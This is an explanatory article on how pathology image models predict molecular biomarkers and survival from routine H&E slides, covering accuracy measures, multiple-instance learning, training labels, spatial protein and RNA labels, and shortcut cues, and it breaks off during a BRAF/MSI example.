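# How pathology algorithms detect tissue features that people do not readily see, and how pathologists can check them

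## What a pathologist sees on a slide, and what can escape the eye

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue and cells. In cancer care, a pathologist looks at a thin stained slice of a tumor under a microscope, decides whether it is cancer and of what type, and judges how aggressive it is likely to be. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have trained image models on scans of the same slices to predict properties that pathologists do not ordinarily read from them, such as whether the tumor carries a certain gene mutation, whether its cells make a certain protein, and how long the patient is likely to live. Some of these predictions agree well with laboratory tests. Often, though, nobody can identify which part of the image a prediction is based on. That makes the prediction hard to check, and the model may be responding to something that merely accompanies the disease in the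 training data rather than to the disease itself.

### From tissue to image

A tissue sample begins to decay as soon as it leaves the body. Laboratory staff therefore put it in formalin, a formaldehyde solution that links neighboring molecules and stops the enzymes that would break the tissue down. They then cut the sample into smaller pieces, draw out the water and soak the pieces in paraffin wax. *Optical super-resolution histology of formalin-fixed paraffin-embedded tissue samples* explains that the wax keeps the tissue stable while an instrument called a microtome slices it. The slices are typically 4 to 5 micrometers thick, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*.

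Two dyes then color the slice. Hematoxylin turns the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink. Slides stained with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E) are routine, cheap and quick to make, and nearly every cancer diagnosis starts with one. A scanner can turn the slide into a whole-slide image, which can measure up to 100,000 pixels on each side, or ten billion pixels in total, according to Couture's 2022 review, *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*. The image also shows defects from preparation and scanning, such as folds in the tissue, air bubbles, uneven cutting and out-of-focus patches.

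### What the pathologist reads, and what takes another test

On a routine slide, a pathologist can see the size and shape of nuclei, how the cells are arranged, whether they form structures such as glands, and whether particular cells are present, such as lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) or dividing cells. *Deep Learning for Molecular Tumor Biomarker Prediction* (Couture, 2020) lists roughly these features. Pathologists use many of them to assign the tumor a grade, which summarizes how much the tissue differs from normal tissue in appearance. They grade by recognizing patterns by eye, and they do not always agree on the result.

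The routine slide does not directly show the tumor's molecular state, which many treatments depend on. A measurable property that guides prognosis or treatment is called a biomarker. To find out whether tumor cells make a given protein, a laboratory uses immunohistochemistry, which treats another slice of the tissue with antibodies that stick to the protein and carry a visible stain. Laboratories sequence DNA to find mutations and RNA to measure gene activity. One biomarker is microsatellite instability (MSI), a state in which faulty DNA repair lets small errors build up in repetitive stretches of the genome. MSI helps predict who will respond to certain immunotherapies, and laboratories test for it with immunohistochemistry or DNA methods.

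These tests cost money and take time, and many hospitals do not run all of them. They also use up tissue, and a small biopsy may have none to spare. A model that worked from the routine slide would avoid these problems, which is the main practical reason for building one.

There has never been a sharp line between what pathologists can and cannot see on a slide. Before the recent image models, they knew that colorectal tumors with MSI tend to contain many lymphocytes, so a careful pathologist could already guess which tumors had MSI with better-than-chance accuracy. The newer claim is that the image contains much more information than these known signs provide.

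### How to read the accuracy figures

An invented example can explain the few measures that studies in this field report. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same type of tumor and 200 of them carry a particular mutation. A model labels each patient positive or negative for the mutation, and DNA sequencing shows which labels are correct.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the mutation whom the model labels positive. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model labels negative. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the counts look like this:

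| | Mutation present | Mutation absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Model negative | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

To interpret one patient's result, a doctor needs to read along the table's rows instead. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, here 180 of 340, or 0.53. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, here 640 of 660, or 0.97. Because almost half of its positive results are wrong, this model would be a poor basis for starting a drug, but it might be a reasonable way to decide who can skip sequencing. Even for that use, the 0.97 should be compared with the 0.80 that would come from labeling every patient negative without looking at a slide.

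PPV and NPV also depend on how common the mutation is. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 0.19 and an NPV of 0.99.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as positive. A lower cutoff raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all possible cutoffs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the mutation scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Papers quote the AUC more than any other figure, but it doesn't show whether the chosen cutoff is sensible or how many of the positive results will be right.

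### An early claim: hormone receptors from breast tissue

The estrogen receptor is a protein that many breast cancers make, and patients whose tumors have it can benefit from drugs that block estrogen. Laboratories test for it with immunohistochemistry. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Assess Hormonal Status From Tissue Microarrays*, Shamai, Binenbaum and colleagues (2019) asked whether a model could predict the result from H&E staining alone. Their 20,600 images, from 5,356 patients, showed tissue microarrays, in which small cores from many patients are mounted on one piece of glass. The model therefore worked from small samples that people had selected rather than from whole slides.

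Their neural networks turned each image into 128 numbers, and a simple statistical model turned those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. If a patient had several images, the researchers averaged the numbers across images before calculating the score. They treated scores below 0.25 as negative, scores above 0.75 as positive, and the rest as inconclusive. Only about half of the patients received a positive or negative result. Among those who did, PPV was 97 or 98 percent in each of the two patient groups, and overall accuracy was a little over 90 percent. NPV was much lower, at 68 percent in the smaller group and 76 percent in the larger.

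Shamai and colleagues described this as noninferior to immunohistochemistry, noting that different laboratory methods for the receptor agree with one another only 81 to 90 percent of the time. This comparison favors the model, because the model's figures cover only the easier half of the patients, while the paper lists no similar exclusion for the laboratory figures. When the model classifies every patient in the larger group, using a single cutoff of 0.5, their counts give a sensitivity of 0.82, a specificity of 0.81 and an NPV of only 0.59. The low NPV matters because a patient wrongly labeled negative might go without hormone-blocking treatment.

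Still, the scores clearly carried information, and some details suggest that this information was about the tumor. Among receptor-positive patients, scores rose with the percentage of cells that had the receptor. The model also gave high scores to some high-grade receptor-positive tumors. Receptor-positive tumors are usually low-grade, so the model was probably not relying on grade alone. Another detail comes from 85 patients whose tumors had tested negative for the estrogen receptor and positive for the progesterone receptor, a combination that some pathologists regard as a laboratory error. Of these patients, 79 percent scored above 0.5, close to the 82 percent among receptor-positive patients. The model may have been right about some of them and the antibody test wrong.

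The researchers could not say what the model had found. They mapped which areas pushed the score up or down, but no recognizable tissue structure emerged from the maps. When they gave the model only stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumor cells, it still reached an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the tumor's epithelial areas alone.

### Four things that "invisible" can mean

Shamai and colleagues wrote of structures "beyond human apprehension", and Couture of patterns "beyond the limits of human perception". Another common term, "subvisual", describes a pattern that carries information but that pathologists do not see, or do not notice and report, without help. These expressions cover at least four different situations, and evidence that would settle the question in one may be useless in another.

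Sometimes pathologists have looked at a feature for years without giving it a name or a meaning, and it becomes plain once somebody points it out. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (Jang, Yim and Lee, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who used generated images to bring out the features that a model associated with faulty DNA repair in stomach cancer. Junior pathologists interpreted slides better with those features as a guide. Researchers also found the tumor adipose feature of colorectal cancer through a model and then taught it to pathologists. The right way to check such a feature is to teach it to people and have them score new slides without knowing the answers. If they agree with each other and their scores predict what the model predicted, the feature is real and visible, and pathologists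 can use it without the model.

In other cases, everything is visible but there is too much of it. Ki-67 is a protein found in dividing cells, and immunohistochemistry makes it easy to see. One way of scoring it required pathologists to find the hotspots, the areas of a breast tumor where the most cells were dividing, and count at least 500 cells there. *Machine-Learning–Based Evaluation of Intratumoral Heterogeneity and Tumor-Stroma Interface for Clinical Guidance* (Laurinavicius, Rasmusson and colleagues, 2021) reports that when three pathologists independently marked the hotspots in 50 images, on average only 26 percent of the hotspot area was common to all three. In the worst image, it was 2 percent. The pathologists could see every stained cell, but they had to assess thousands of cells spread over a large area, without an agreed definition of exactly what a hotspot was.

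The same thing can happen on a routine slide, which may contain hundreds of thousands of nuclei. A slight increase in their average size is much harder to see than a single large nucleus. Couture cites a model of chromosomal instability in which measurements showed that the regions with high predictions had larger tumor nuclei. Pathologists can check for such a difference by defining the quantity exactly and measuring it with software. They can verify the software's counts in small fields, but they can't use their overall impression of the slide as a reference, because the accuracy of that impression is in doubt. Laurinavicius and colleagues argue for testing such measurements against patient outcomes. This approach was useful for Ki-67. In two later groups of breast cancer patients, a measure of how unevenly the dividing cells were distributed predicted survival better than either the average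 or the hotspots that people had marked by hand.

The estrogen-receptor model is an example of a third situation, in which a model relies on a statistical pattern that no one can describe. Without a description, pathologists can't learn to recognize the pattern and software can't be written to measure it. Researchers can still test the model by comparing its predictions with an independent laboratory test in patients whose data weren't used to develop it, preferably at other hospitals. They can also alter the image and see whether the score changes. Someone may eventually describe the pattern, and it could then be taught or measured.

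A feature that a model detects may have nothing to do with biology. Hospitals stain and scan slides differently, which leaves traces in the images. Couture describes an analysis by Howard and colleagues of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tumor slides and genetic data. After they evened out the colors, a model could still identify which hospital had submitted a slide. Since hospitals also treat different mixes of patients, identifying the hospital helps a model predict a mutation or survival time. Pathologists would not see these traces either, but detecting them is not a discovery about cancer. Comparing the model's predictions with a molecular test doesn't expose the problem if the patients used for evaluation come from the same hospitals as the training patients, because the traces help predict the right answer for them too. To detect it, researchers have to evaluate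 the model on slides from hospitals that contributed none of the training slides.

You cannot tell from an accuracy figure alone which of the four a model depends on. Shamai and colleagues had tissue from a single Canadian institution, and they expected each new site to need an additional network trained on its own scans. Couture adds that microarrays have their own batch effects, since one slide holds tissue from many patients. The scores in Shamai and colleagues' study were linked to the percentage of receptor-positive cells, so the model is unlikely to have picked up only laboratory traces, but this does not show how much those traces contributed to its accuracy.

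### What models now predict, and how good the studies are

Jang and colleagues searched the literature from January 2015 to March 2026 and found 110 studies that predicted or measured molecular biomarkers from tissue images in cancers of the digestive tract, liver, bile ducts and pancreas. Colorectal cancer accounts for 60 of them and stomach cancer for 26. The most common target is MSI, with 42 studies, followed by gene mutations with 26 and molecular subtypes (groupings of tumors by their overall molecular profile) with 19. Another 17 deal with prognosis or response to treatment. Most of the models use routine slides, but some use immunohistochemistry instead.

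The models do best at predicting MSI, with several studies reporting AUCs above 0.90. They do much worse at predicting mutations in KRAS, a gene that often drives colorectal cancer. The difference is clearest within a single study, where the patients and methods are the same for every target. In 2023, Niehues and colleagues trained models on 2,190 colorectal cancer patients and tested them on 2,448 others. The AUCs were 0.92 to 0.94 for MSI and 0.82 to 0.85 for mutations in the gene BRAF, but only 0.52 to 0.67 for KRAS and two other genes (chance is 0.50).

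Jang and colleagues suggest that a biomarker is predictable to the extent that it changes the tissue in recognizable ways. This seems right, and it helps explain the MSI results. Lymphocytes were already a known sign of MSI, so a high AUC for predicting it could come largely from features a pathologist can see, and is not strong evidence for patterns that only a machine can find.

Performance often drops when a model is tested on patients from elsewhere. An MSI model by Yamashita and colleagues had an AUC of 0.931 on slides from its home institution and 0.779 on outside ones. For a model from Jang's group that predicts five gene mutations in stomach cancer, the AUC range fell from 0.661–0.862 to 0.572–0.688. But an MSI model that Echle and colleagues trained on 7,311 patients from several collections had an AUC of 0.92 internally and 0.95 or higher on an outside group. The large and varied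 training data probably helped.

The KRAS results show how much study design can matter. The highest AUC for KRAS in the review's tables, 0.895, comes from 435 cases at a single hospital, with no outside test. Tien and colleagues tested another model on an outside collection and found an AUC of 0.61. Because the two models were tested differently, these figures don't establish that the first is better.

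A model with a good AUC can also have a cutoff that makes it unsuitable for some uses. When Petäinen and colleagues tested models for faulty DNA repair on outside patients, specificity was above 0.96 but sensitivity was between 0.50 and 0.68. At those cutoffs, the models missed about a third to a half of the tumors with faulty repair, so they could not be used to decide who can skip the laboratory test.

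Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Many of the studies were retrospective and used slides from one center. Few checked calibration, meaning whether about 30 in 100 patients given a 30 percent probability of having the biomarker actually have it. The studies differed so much in patients, methods and measures that the reviewers did not try to pool the results. They also expect that successful models were more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones, so the published figures are probably too high on average. Two of the three reviewers also co-wrote several of the studies they reviewed.

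## Training a model when no one can mark the feature

To train a model that finds dividing cells, pathologists first mark dividing cells on a set of slides. They can't do this for a KRAS mutation, because nobody knows how, or whether, it changes the tissue's appearance. Researchers instead get the label by sequencing the tumor, then train the model on slides paired with their sequencing results. Given enough pairs, the model may learn a pattern in the images that is associated with the mutation, without anyone having to see the pattern.

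Any recorded fact about the patient can serve as the label, such as a protein measurement or the date of death. But training only pushes the model to match the label, so it can learn any pattern that correlates with the label.

### From a slide to lists of numbers

A whole-slide image is too large for a network to process in one piece, so software removes the blank glass and cuts the tissue into square tiles. A standard slide yields tens of thousands of tiles, according to *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* (2024), which introduced the encoder Prov-GigaPath. The encoder uses tiles 256 pixels wide. Microsoft's model card, *Prov GigaPath*, gives the resolution as half a micrometer per pixel, so each tile covers 128 micrometers of tissue on a side, with room for about a hundred cells.

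The encoder is a neural network that turns each tile into a list of numbers, called an embedding. UNI2, the encoder that *HEmIF-Bench* (Zhao and Park, 2026) used as its standard for comparison, produces 1,536 numbers per tile. Most of these numbers have no meaning on their own, but tiles of similar tissue get similar lists.

A few hundred sequenced tumors are not enough to teach an encoder which differences between tiles matter. Developers therefore pretrain encoders on unlabeled slides, which hospitals have in large numbers. In one common method of this self-supervised training, software makes two altered copies of a tile, for example by cropping it differently and shifting its colors. The network learns to produce similar embeddings for the two copies, and a safeguard keeps it from giving every tile the same numbers. This favors features that survive the alterations, such as the shape of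 the nuclei or the texture of the stroma. In another method, the software hides part of a tile and the network learns to predict it from the rest.

An encoder pretrained on a very large number of slides is called a foundation model, and researchers can reuse it for many tasks. Prov-GigaPath's developers pretrained it on 1.3 billion tiles from 171,189 slides of more than 30,000 patients. The company Bioptimus reports pretraining its encoder, H-optimus-1, on over 1 million slides from more than 800,000 patients.

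### From thousands of tiles to one prediction

Multiple-instance learning trains a model on slides that each have one label from the laboratory but thousands of embeddings from the encoder. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) starts from a strict version of the problem, in which every tile has a hidden label of 0 or 1 and the slide is positive if at least one tile is. This version suits cancer detection, since one cluster of malignant cells makes the whole slide malignant. It is less suited to labels such as MSI or short survival, which might show only in the mixture of many tiles.

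A simple way to combine the tiles is to score each one and keep the highest score, but then one tile decides everything and training learns little from the others. Averaging all the embeddings has the opposite weakness, because a small area of tumor can disappear among thousands of tiles of normal tissue. Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average in which the model sets the weights itself:

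sₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

z = Σₖ aₖ hₖ

Here hₖ is the embedding of tile k. Training adjusts the numbers in the matrix V and the vector w, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The result, sₖ, is a single score for the tile. The second line, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive attention weights, aₖ, that add up to 1. The slide embedding z is the sum of the tile embeddings, each multiplied by its weight.

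Suppose a slide has only three tiles, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If each tile embedding had only two numbers, such as (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.6), the slide embedding would be about (0.74, 0.20). A plain average would give (0.40, 0.40), with much less influence from the distinctive first tile.

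The same scores have less effect when there are more tiles. Among 10,000 tiles, one tile with a score of 2 would get a weight of only 0.0007 if all the others scored 0. It would need a score of about 9.2 to get half of the total weight.

Nobody tells the model which tiles deserve weight. A final layer turns z into a probability, and training compares that probability with the label. If giving more weight to tiles full of lymphocytes brings the predictions closer to the MSI results, then V and w shift in that direction over many slides. (Whether the weights also explain a prediction to a person is a separate question.)

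Ilse and colleagues tested the method on small sets of images labelled for features that pathologists could see. On 100 colon images, attention reached an AUC of 0.968, compared with 0.940 for averaging the embeddings. On 58 breast images, attention made little difference: its best version reached 0.799, compared with 0.796 for averaging.

The order of the tiles has no effect on z, so the model can miss patterns larger than a tile, such as how far the lymphocytes are from the edge of the tumor. Prov-GigaPath keeps some of this context by adding a stage that processes a slide's tiles together.

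### What training changes

The loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label. Training lowers it by making small changes to the model's internal numbers, called parameters. For a yes/no label, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If a tumor has the mutation and the model assigned that a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so confident errors produce the largest losses.

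Researchers also have to decide which parameters to train. They can freeze the encoder, compute every embedding once, and train only the attention layer and the final layer. If each embedding has 1,536 numbers and V is the largest size that Ilse and colleagues tried, V has about 390,000 parameters, while a large encoder has hundreds of millions. A frozen encoder therefore suits a study with a few hundred patients. But the later layers receive only the embedding, so if the encoder learned during pretraining to discard a faint texture, training them on more labeled data can't recover it.

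Fine-tuning changes the encoder too, so it can recover features of that kind. Researchers built EAGLE, for example, by fine-tuning a foundation model to predict a mutation that guides lung cancer treatment. But with more parameters to adjust, the model can more easily memorize its training patients, so fine-tuning generally needs more labels. Low-rank adaptation is a compromise that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

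### One laboratory result per slide

Arslan, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers*, asked how many molecular properties a model can learn from one label per slide. They used 10,954 slides from 8,890 patients with 32 types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas and compiled 4,031 yes/no labels. For each label, they divided the patients into three groups and trained three networks, each on two of the groups and tested on the third, for a total of 12,093 networks.

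The researchers trained each network from scratch, without a foundation model or attention. They gave every tile the label of its slide and averaged the tile scores to get the slide's score. They cite a benchmarking study in which such tile-based models tended to do better than multiple-instance learning. While training each network to predict the label, they also trained it to reconstruct the original tile from its embedding, hoping to keep image noise out of the embedding.

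| Type of label | Networks | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clinical biomarkers, including grade, tumor type and MSI | 135 | 0.742 |
| Survival and response to treatment | 480 | 0.671 |
| Unusually high or low protein level | 1,728 | 0.666 |
| Molecular subtypes and gene signatures | 810 | 0.653 |
| Unusually high or low gene activity | 3,090 | 0.637 |
| Mutations in cancer genes | 5,850 | 0.636 |

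Most of these predictions were weak. Half of the networks had an AUC below 0.644, and only 5 percent exceeded 0.834. The best-predicted group in the table includes tumor grade and tumor type, which pathologists already read from the same slides. For mutations in TP53, which occur in many cancers, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.7 in 7 of the 22 cancers tested. Arslan and colleagues suggest that tumors with these mutations tend to look less like normal tissue. If so, the networks may have relied partly on the visible signs of high grade.

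Some of the high AUCs are probably inflated. During training, the researchers kept the version of each network that had the best AUC on the test group, and then reported that AUC. They also accepted labels with as few as ten positive patients, which leaves three or four in each test group. With 3 positive and 100 negative patients, a network that had learned nothing would score above 0.8 about 4 percent of the time. Among thousands of networks, chance alone would produce many such scores. Arslan and colleagues warn that the AUC is less reliable when positive cases are few, and that hospital traces in the archive's slides could have biased the results.

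Other figures in the pan-cancer study are probably too low. Arslan and colleagues' networks predicted MSI in colon cancer with a mean AUC of only 0.716, while Niehues and colleagues reached 0.92 or more. The patients and methods differ, but MSI clearly leaves a stronger trace on the slide than Arslan's networks detected. A low AUC in the pan-cancer study may therefore mean that the property leaves little trace, or that the network was not trained well enough to find it. Arslan and colleagues recommend retraining the weak models with more data to find out which.

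They also repeated the mutation experiments on a second public collection, covering 176 genes in seven cancers. The mean AUC for each cancer ranged from 0.567 to 0.672, compared with 0.578 to 0.655 in the original archive. This supports the finding that prediction is weak but real. It does not show that a network trained on one collection works on the other, because the researchers say they repeated the experiments, not that they tested the finished networks.

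Labels of this kind also contain errors. A laboratory test can be wrong, or the DNA may come from a different part of the tumor than the slice on the slide. Suppose that 10 percent of the patients recorded as positive are really negative, 10 percent of those recorded as negative are really positive, and the errors are random. A perfect model would then appear to have an AUC of 0.90, and a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.74. Random errors of this size make training harder and make good models look worse, but they don't bias the model toward a particular mistake, as systematic errors do. If a test regularly misses weakly positive tumors, a model trained on its results will learn to miss them too, and comparing the model with the same test will not reveal the problem.

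Turning a measurement into a yes-or-no label adds further errors. Arslan and colleagues counted gene activity as unusually high if it was more than two standard deviations above the mean, so a tumor at 1.9 counted as ordinary. They counted only changes to one or a few DNA letters as mutations, so a tumor that had lost the entire gene could count as unmutated, even if the loss had the same effect on its cells as a smaller change.

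The amount of tumor on the slide matters too, especially when every tile inherits the slide's label. Normal tissue on a positive slide is then labeled positive, although it may look exactly like normal tissue on a negative slide. The best the network can do is score such tiles near 0.5. If tumor tiles with the mutation score 0.8, a slide with 90 percent tumor would average 0.77, but one with 30 percent would average only 0.59, which is hard to distinguish from a slide with no mutation. Attention can reduce this dilution by giving normal tiles little weight, but it can't help when a small biopsy contains too few tumor cells to show the pattern. Arslan and colleagues found some tendency for biomarkers to be easier to predict on slides with more tumor, though the percentage of tumor cells alone did not predict the biomarkers.

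### Survival time as a label

Survival is harder to use as a label because follow-up is incomplete. Some patients are still alive when the study ends and others move away, so researchers know only that these patients survived for at least a certain time. Arslan and colleagues reduced survival to yes/no labels, which can give a patient who dropped out alive after six months the same label as one who was alive after ten years.

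The Cox loss, named after the statistician David Cox, makes better use of the dates. The model gives every patient a risk score r. At each death, the loss asks how well the scores would have picked out the patient who died from all those still under observation at that moment:

loss = −Σᵢ ln [ exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) ]

The outer sum runs over every patient i who died. The inner sum runs over everyone still under observation just before that death, including patient i. The fraction in brackets is the same softmax, applied to patients instead of tiles.

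An example with four invented patients shows how the loss is calculated. Anna dies after 10 months, Ben leaves the study alive after 14, Carla dies after 20, and David is alive when the study ends at 30. The model gives them risk scores of 2, 0, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 1. When Anna dies, all four are under observation, and her share is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.61. When Carla dies, only she and David remain, and her share is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. The loss is −ln(0.61) − ln(0.73), or about 0.81. If all four had the same score, the shares would be 1/4 and 1/2 and the loss would be 2.08. Ben is included only while he is under observation, so the calculation does not need his date of death.

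The loss depends only on the order in which patients died, so the scores rank patients and don't predict survival in months. Studies usually report the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher risk score died earlier. An index of 0.5 is chance, as with the AUC. When Zhao and Park combined frozen UNI2 embeddings by attention, the index for overall survival was 0.719 in about 450 patients with colon cancer and 0.608 in 478 with lung cancer.

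Survival depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and treatment as well as on how aggressive the tumor is. A model can lower its loss by picking up any visible trace of these factors. A model that predicts survival well may therefore have learned something about the patient's general health and little about the cancer, and its loss does not show whether this has happened.

### Cancer that is not on the slide

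The label can even describe tissue that is not on the slide. When doctors suspect prostate cancer, they take tissue samples with thin needles, which sometimes miss the tumor. Chelebian and colleagues took prostate biopsies that pathologists had judged benign and labeled each one by whether there was cancer elsewhere in the prostate. If a model can predict this label, tissue that looks healthy must differ in some way between men with and without a tumor.

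This is perhaps the clearest use of an outside label, since pathologists had examined the slides and found nothing to mark. But the label alone can't explain why the tissue differs. The tumor may alter the tissue around it, or the tissue may have been abnormal before the tumor formed. Or the pathologist may have overlooked a few cancer cells, in which case the model has detected ordinary cancer. Other pathologists can rule out most such cases by re-examining the biopsies, perhaps with antibody stains. The negative labels are harder to check, because a man counted as free of cancer may have a tumor that no biopsy has sampled yet. Longer follow-up makes this less likely.

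### A label for every position

When a slide has only one label, the model has to work out where on the slide the evidence is. Some laboratory methods instead provide a label for each small area, or even each cell, by measuring molecules and recording their positions. Multiplex immunofluorescence, for example, uses antibodies with fluorescent dyes to make many proteins visible on a single slice of tissue. This is useful because, as Hoifung Poon of Microsoft Research told IBM Think, a cell's shape roughly shows its type but not its internal state, such as whether an immune cell is active or exhausted. The method can cost thousands of dollars per sample, whereas Microsoft's *GigaTIME* puts the price of a routine slide image at $5 to $10.

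Position labels can also replace annotations that people make unreliably. In *An AI-Ready Multiplex Staining Dataset for Reproducible and Accurate Characterization*, Ghahremani, Marino and colleagues (2023) report disagreement of more than 50 percent between pathologists who label immune cells by eye. Because some subtypes of immune cells can't be marked on a routine slide at all, *Immunocto* (2024), a large collection of labeled immune cells, takes its labels from fluorescence images of the same tissue.

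This works only if each point on the routine image corresponds to the same point on the molecular map. The safest way to ensure that is to stain the same slice twice. Laboratories often use neighboring slices instead, but a lymphocyte is not much wider than a slice is thick, so the next slice may contain different cells. Manesse, Wood and colleagues (2019), who work for a company that sells a same-slice method, make this point about T cells in *34th Annual Meeting & Pre-Conference Programs*.

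Even two images of the same slice don't line up, because technicians remove and remount the glass, and washing can stretch the tissue. Software first finds distinctive points in both images, such as the corner of a gland, and matches those that look alike. Many of these matches are wrong, so the program calculates a shift, rotation and change of scale from a few randomly chosen matches and counts how many of the others fit. It repeats this many times and keeps the version that fits the most matches. According to the review *Histopathology-centered Computational Evolution of Spatial Omics* (2026), the developers of ROSIE, a model that predicts protein images from routine slides, aligned their training images this way. Some programs then bend the image locally to correct for stretching.

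The remaining error is perhaps a few micrometers, which matters a great deal at the scale of a cell. One can measure it by outlining the nuclei in both images and calculating the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.39 for two round nuclei of equal size that are off by half their width. A model trained on image pairs misaligned this much would often receive the protein level of the wrong cell. It might still learn which regions contain T cells, but not which individual cells are T cells.

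GigaTIME, a model presented in *Multimodal AI generates virtual population for tumor microenvironment modeling* (Valanarasu et al., 2025), shows how much data such labels can provide. It predicts images of 21 proteins from a tile of a routine slide, and was trained on 40 million cells that had both routine-slide and protein images. A summary by BestHub reports that these cells came from only 21 slides, and that after alignment the team kept the 10 million best-matched cells. Zhao and Park likewise give the training set as 21 patients with lung cancer. Because cells from one patient share the same genes and the same staining, 21 patients are a small sample of the ways in which tumors differ, even with millions of cells.

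The team then applied GigaTIME to routine slides from 14,256 patients and found 1,234 statistically significant associations between the predicted proteins and mutations, tumor stage or survival. Because GigaTIME computes its protein images from the routine slide alone, an association between a predicted protein and a mutation shows that the slide contains information about the mutation, but the real protein may or may not differ in those patients. Microsoft also reports a correlation of 0.88 between patients from the Providence hospitals and those in The Cancer Genome Atlas, but this compares the model's average predictions for each cancer subtype in the two groups, not measured proteins. There is better evidence for PD-L1, a protein that matters for immunotherapy. *Multimodal AI mapping with GigaTIME reveals spatial immune signaling states* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the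 predicted level of PD-L1 rises with the PD-L1 scores from patients' antibody tests, but doesn't state how strong the relationship is.

Tests against measured proteins from other collections have given modest results. Zhao and Park compared predicted and measured CD3, a protein that marks T cells, in lung cancer tissue from an outside collection, averaging both over squares 8 micrometers wide. GigaTIME's rank correlation was 0.250, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relationship, and the best of the five models they tested reached 0.265. In colorectal cancer, *A Generative Foundation Model for Multimodal Histopathology* (2026) reports slide-level correlations for GigaTIME of 0.437 for E-cadherin and 0.565 for keratins, two kinds of protein typical of epithelial cells. The developers of a competing model ran that test, and GigaTIME had been trained on lung tissue. The colorectal figures might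 also be higher because epithelium forms large areas that anyone can see on a routine slide, while T cells are small and scattered.

CANVAS, a model from Stanford, draws on a larger dataset of 457 patients with lung cancer and more than 18 million cells. Technology Networks' *AI Maps Tumor Cell Neighborhoods From Standard Pathology Slides* reports that the researchers matched the protein maps to the routine slides cell by cell. But CANVAS predicts which of ten types of neighborhood an area belongs to, where each type is a typical mixture of cancer, immune and supporting cells. This is easier than predicting the protein level of a single cell, and less sensitive to small alignment errors. The researchers then applied CANVAS to archived slides from over 5,000 patients and found that a neighborhood rich in neutrophils, a type of immune cell, was associated with worse survival and a poorer response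 to immunotherapy. The article doesn't report how often the predicted neighborhoods matched measured ones in patients left out of training.

Gene activity can also provide position labels. In a common method, technicians stain and photograph a slice on a surface covered with tiny spots. Each spot captures the RNA above it and adds a code for its position, and sequencing then shows which genes were active where. The photograph and the map are easier to align because they come from the same slice, but a spot is often about 50 micrometers wide and mixes several cells. STimage, from the QIMR Berghofer institute in Australia, learns from such data. ICT&health reports that its developers applied it to breast, skin and kidney cancer and to a rare liver disease, and that it gives a degree of certainty with each prediction. A similar model, *DeepSpot* (2025), predicted gene activity for 1,792 patients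 in The Cancer Genome Atlas whose tumors had an RNA measurement for the sample as a whole. Researchers can use that measurement to check whether the predicted total for a gene is about right, but not whether the model put the activity in the right place.

Zhao and Park tested whether models trained on position labels are also better at other tasks, such as predicting survival. On seven datasets, they compared the protein images generated by five such models, and the models' embeddings, with embeddings from UNI2, which had learned from routine slides alone. The protein images did worse than UNI2's embeddings in all 35 comparisons. The five models' embeddings did worse too, except those of MIPHEI-ViT, which were about as good as UNI2's. MIPHEI-ViT was the only one of the five whose developers started from a pathology foundation model, H-optimus-0, which they adjusted by low-rank adaptation.

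That model allowed a direct comparison between a frozen encoder and an adapted one. Adaptation improved the classification of immune cells in slides from the colorectal collection used to train MIPHEI-ViT. However, the test set had only four slides, and the model's developers had already used two of them to monitor training. On breast tissue, adaptation made no statistically significant difference. Zhao and Park attribute results like these to the small number of tissue samples measured both ways, compared with the very large collections of routine slides used to train the foundation models.

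## What the model may be relying on instead

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the developers want the model to detect. Some shortcuts are biological, such as a second molecular change that often accompanies the one of interest. Others come from how a hospital stains and scans its slides, or from which patients it treats. Staining shortcuts usually fail when a model is tested at new hospitals, but such testing may not reveal a biological shortcut, because it can work equally well at every hospital.

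### A BRAF model that detects only MSI

In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations and MSI often occur together. An invented group of 1,000 tumors shows what this can do to an accuracy figure:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| No MSI | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

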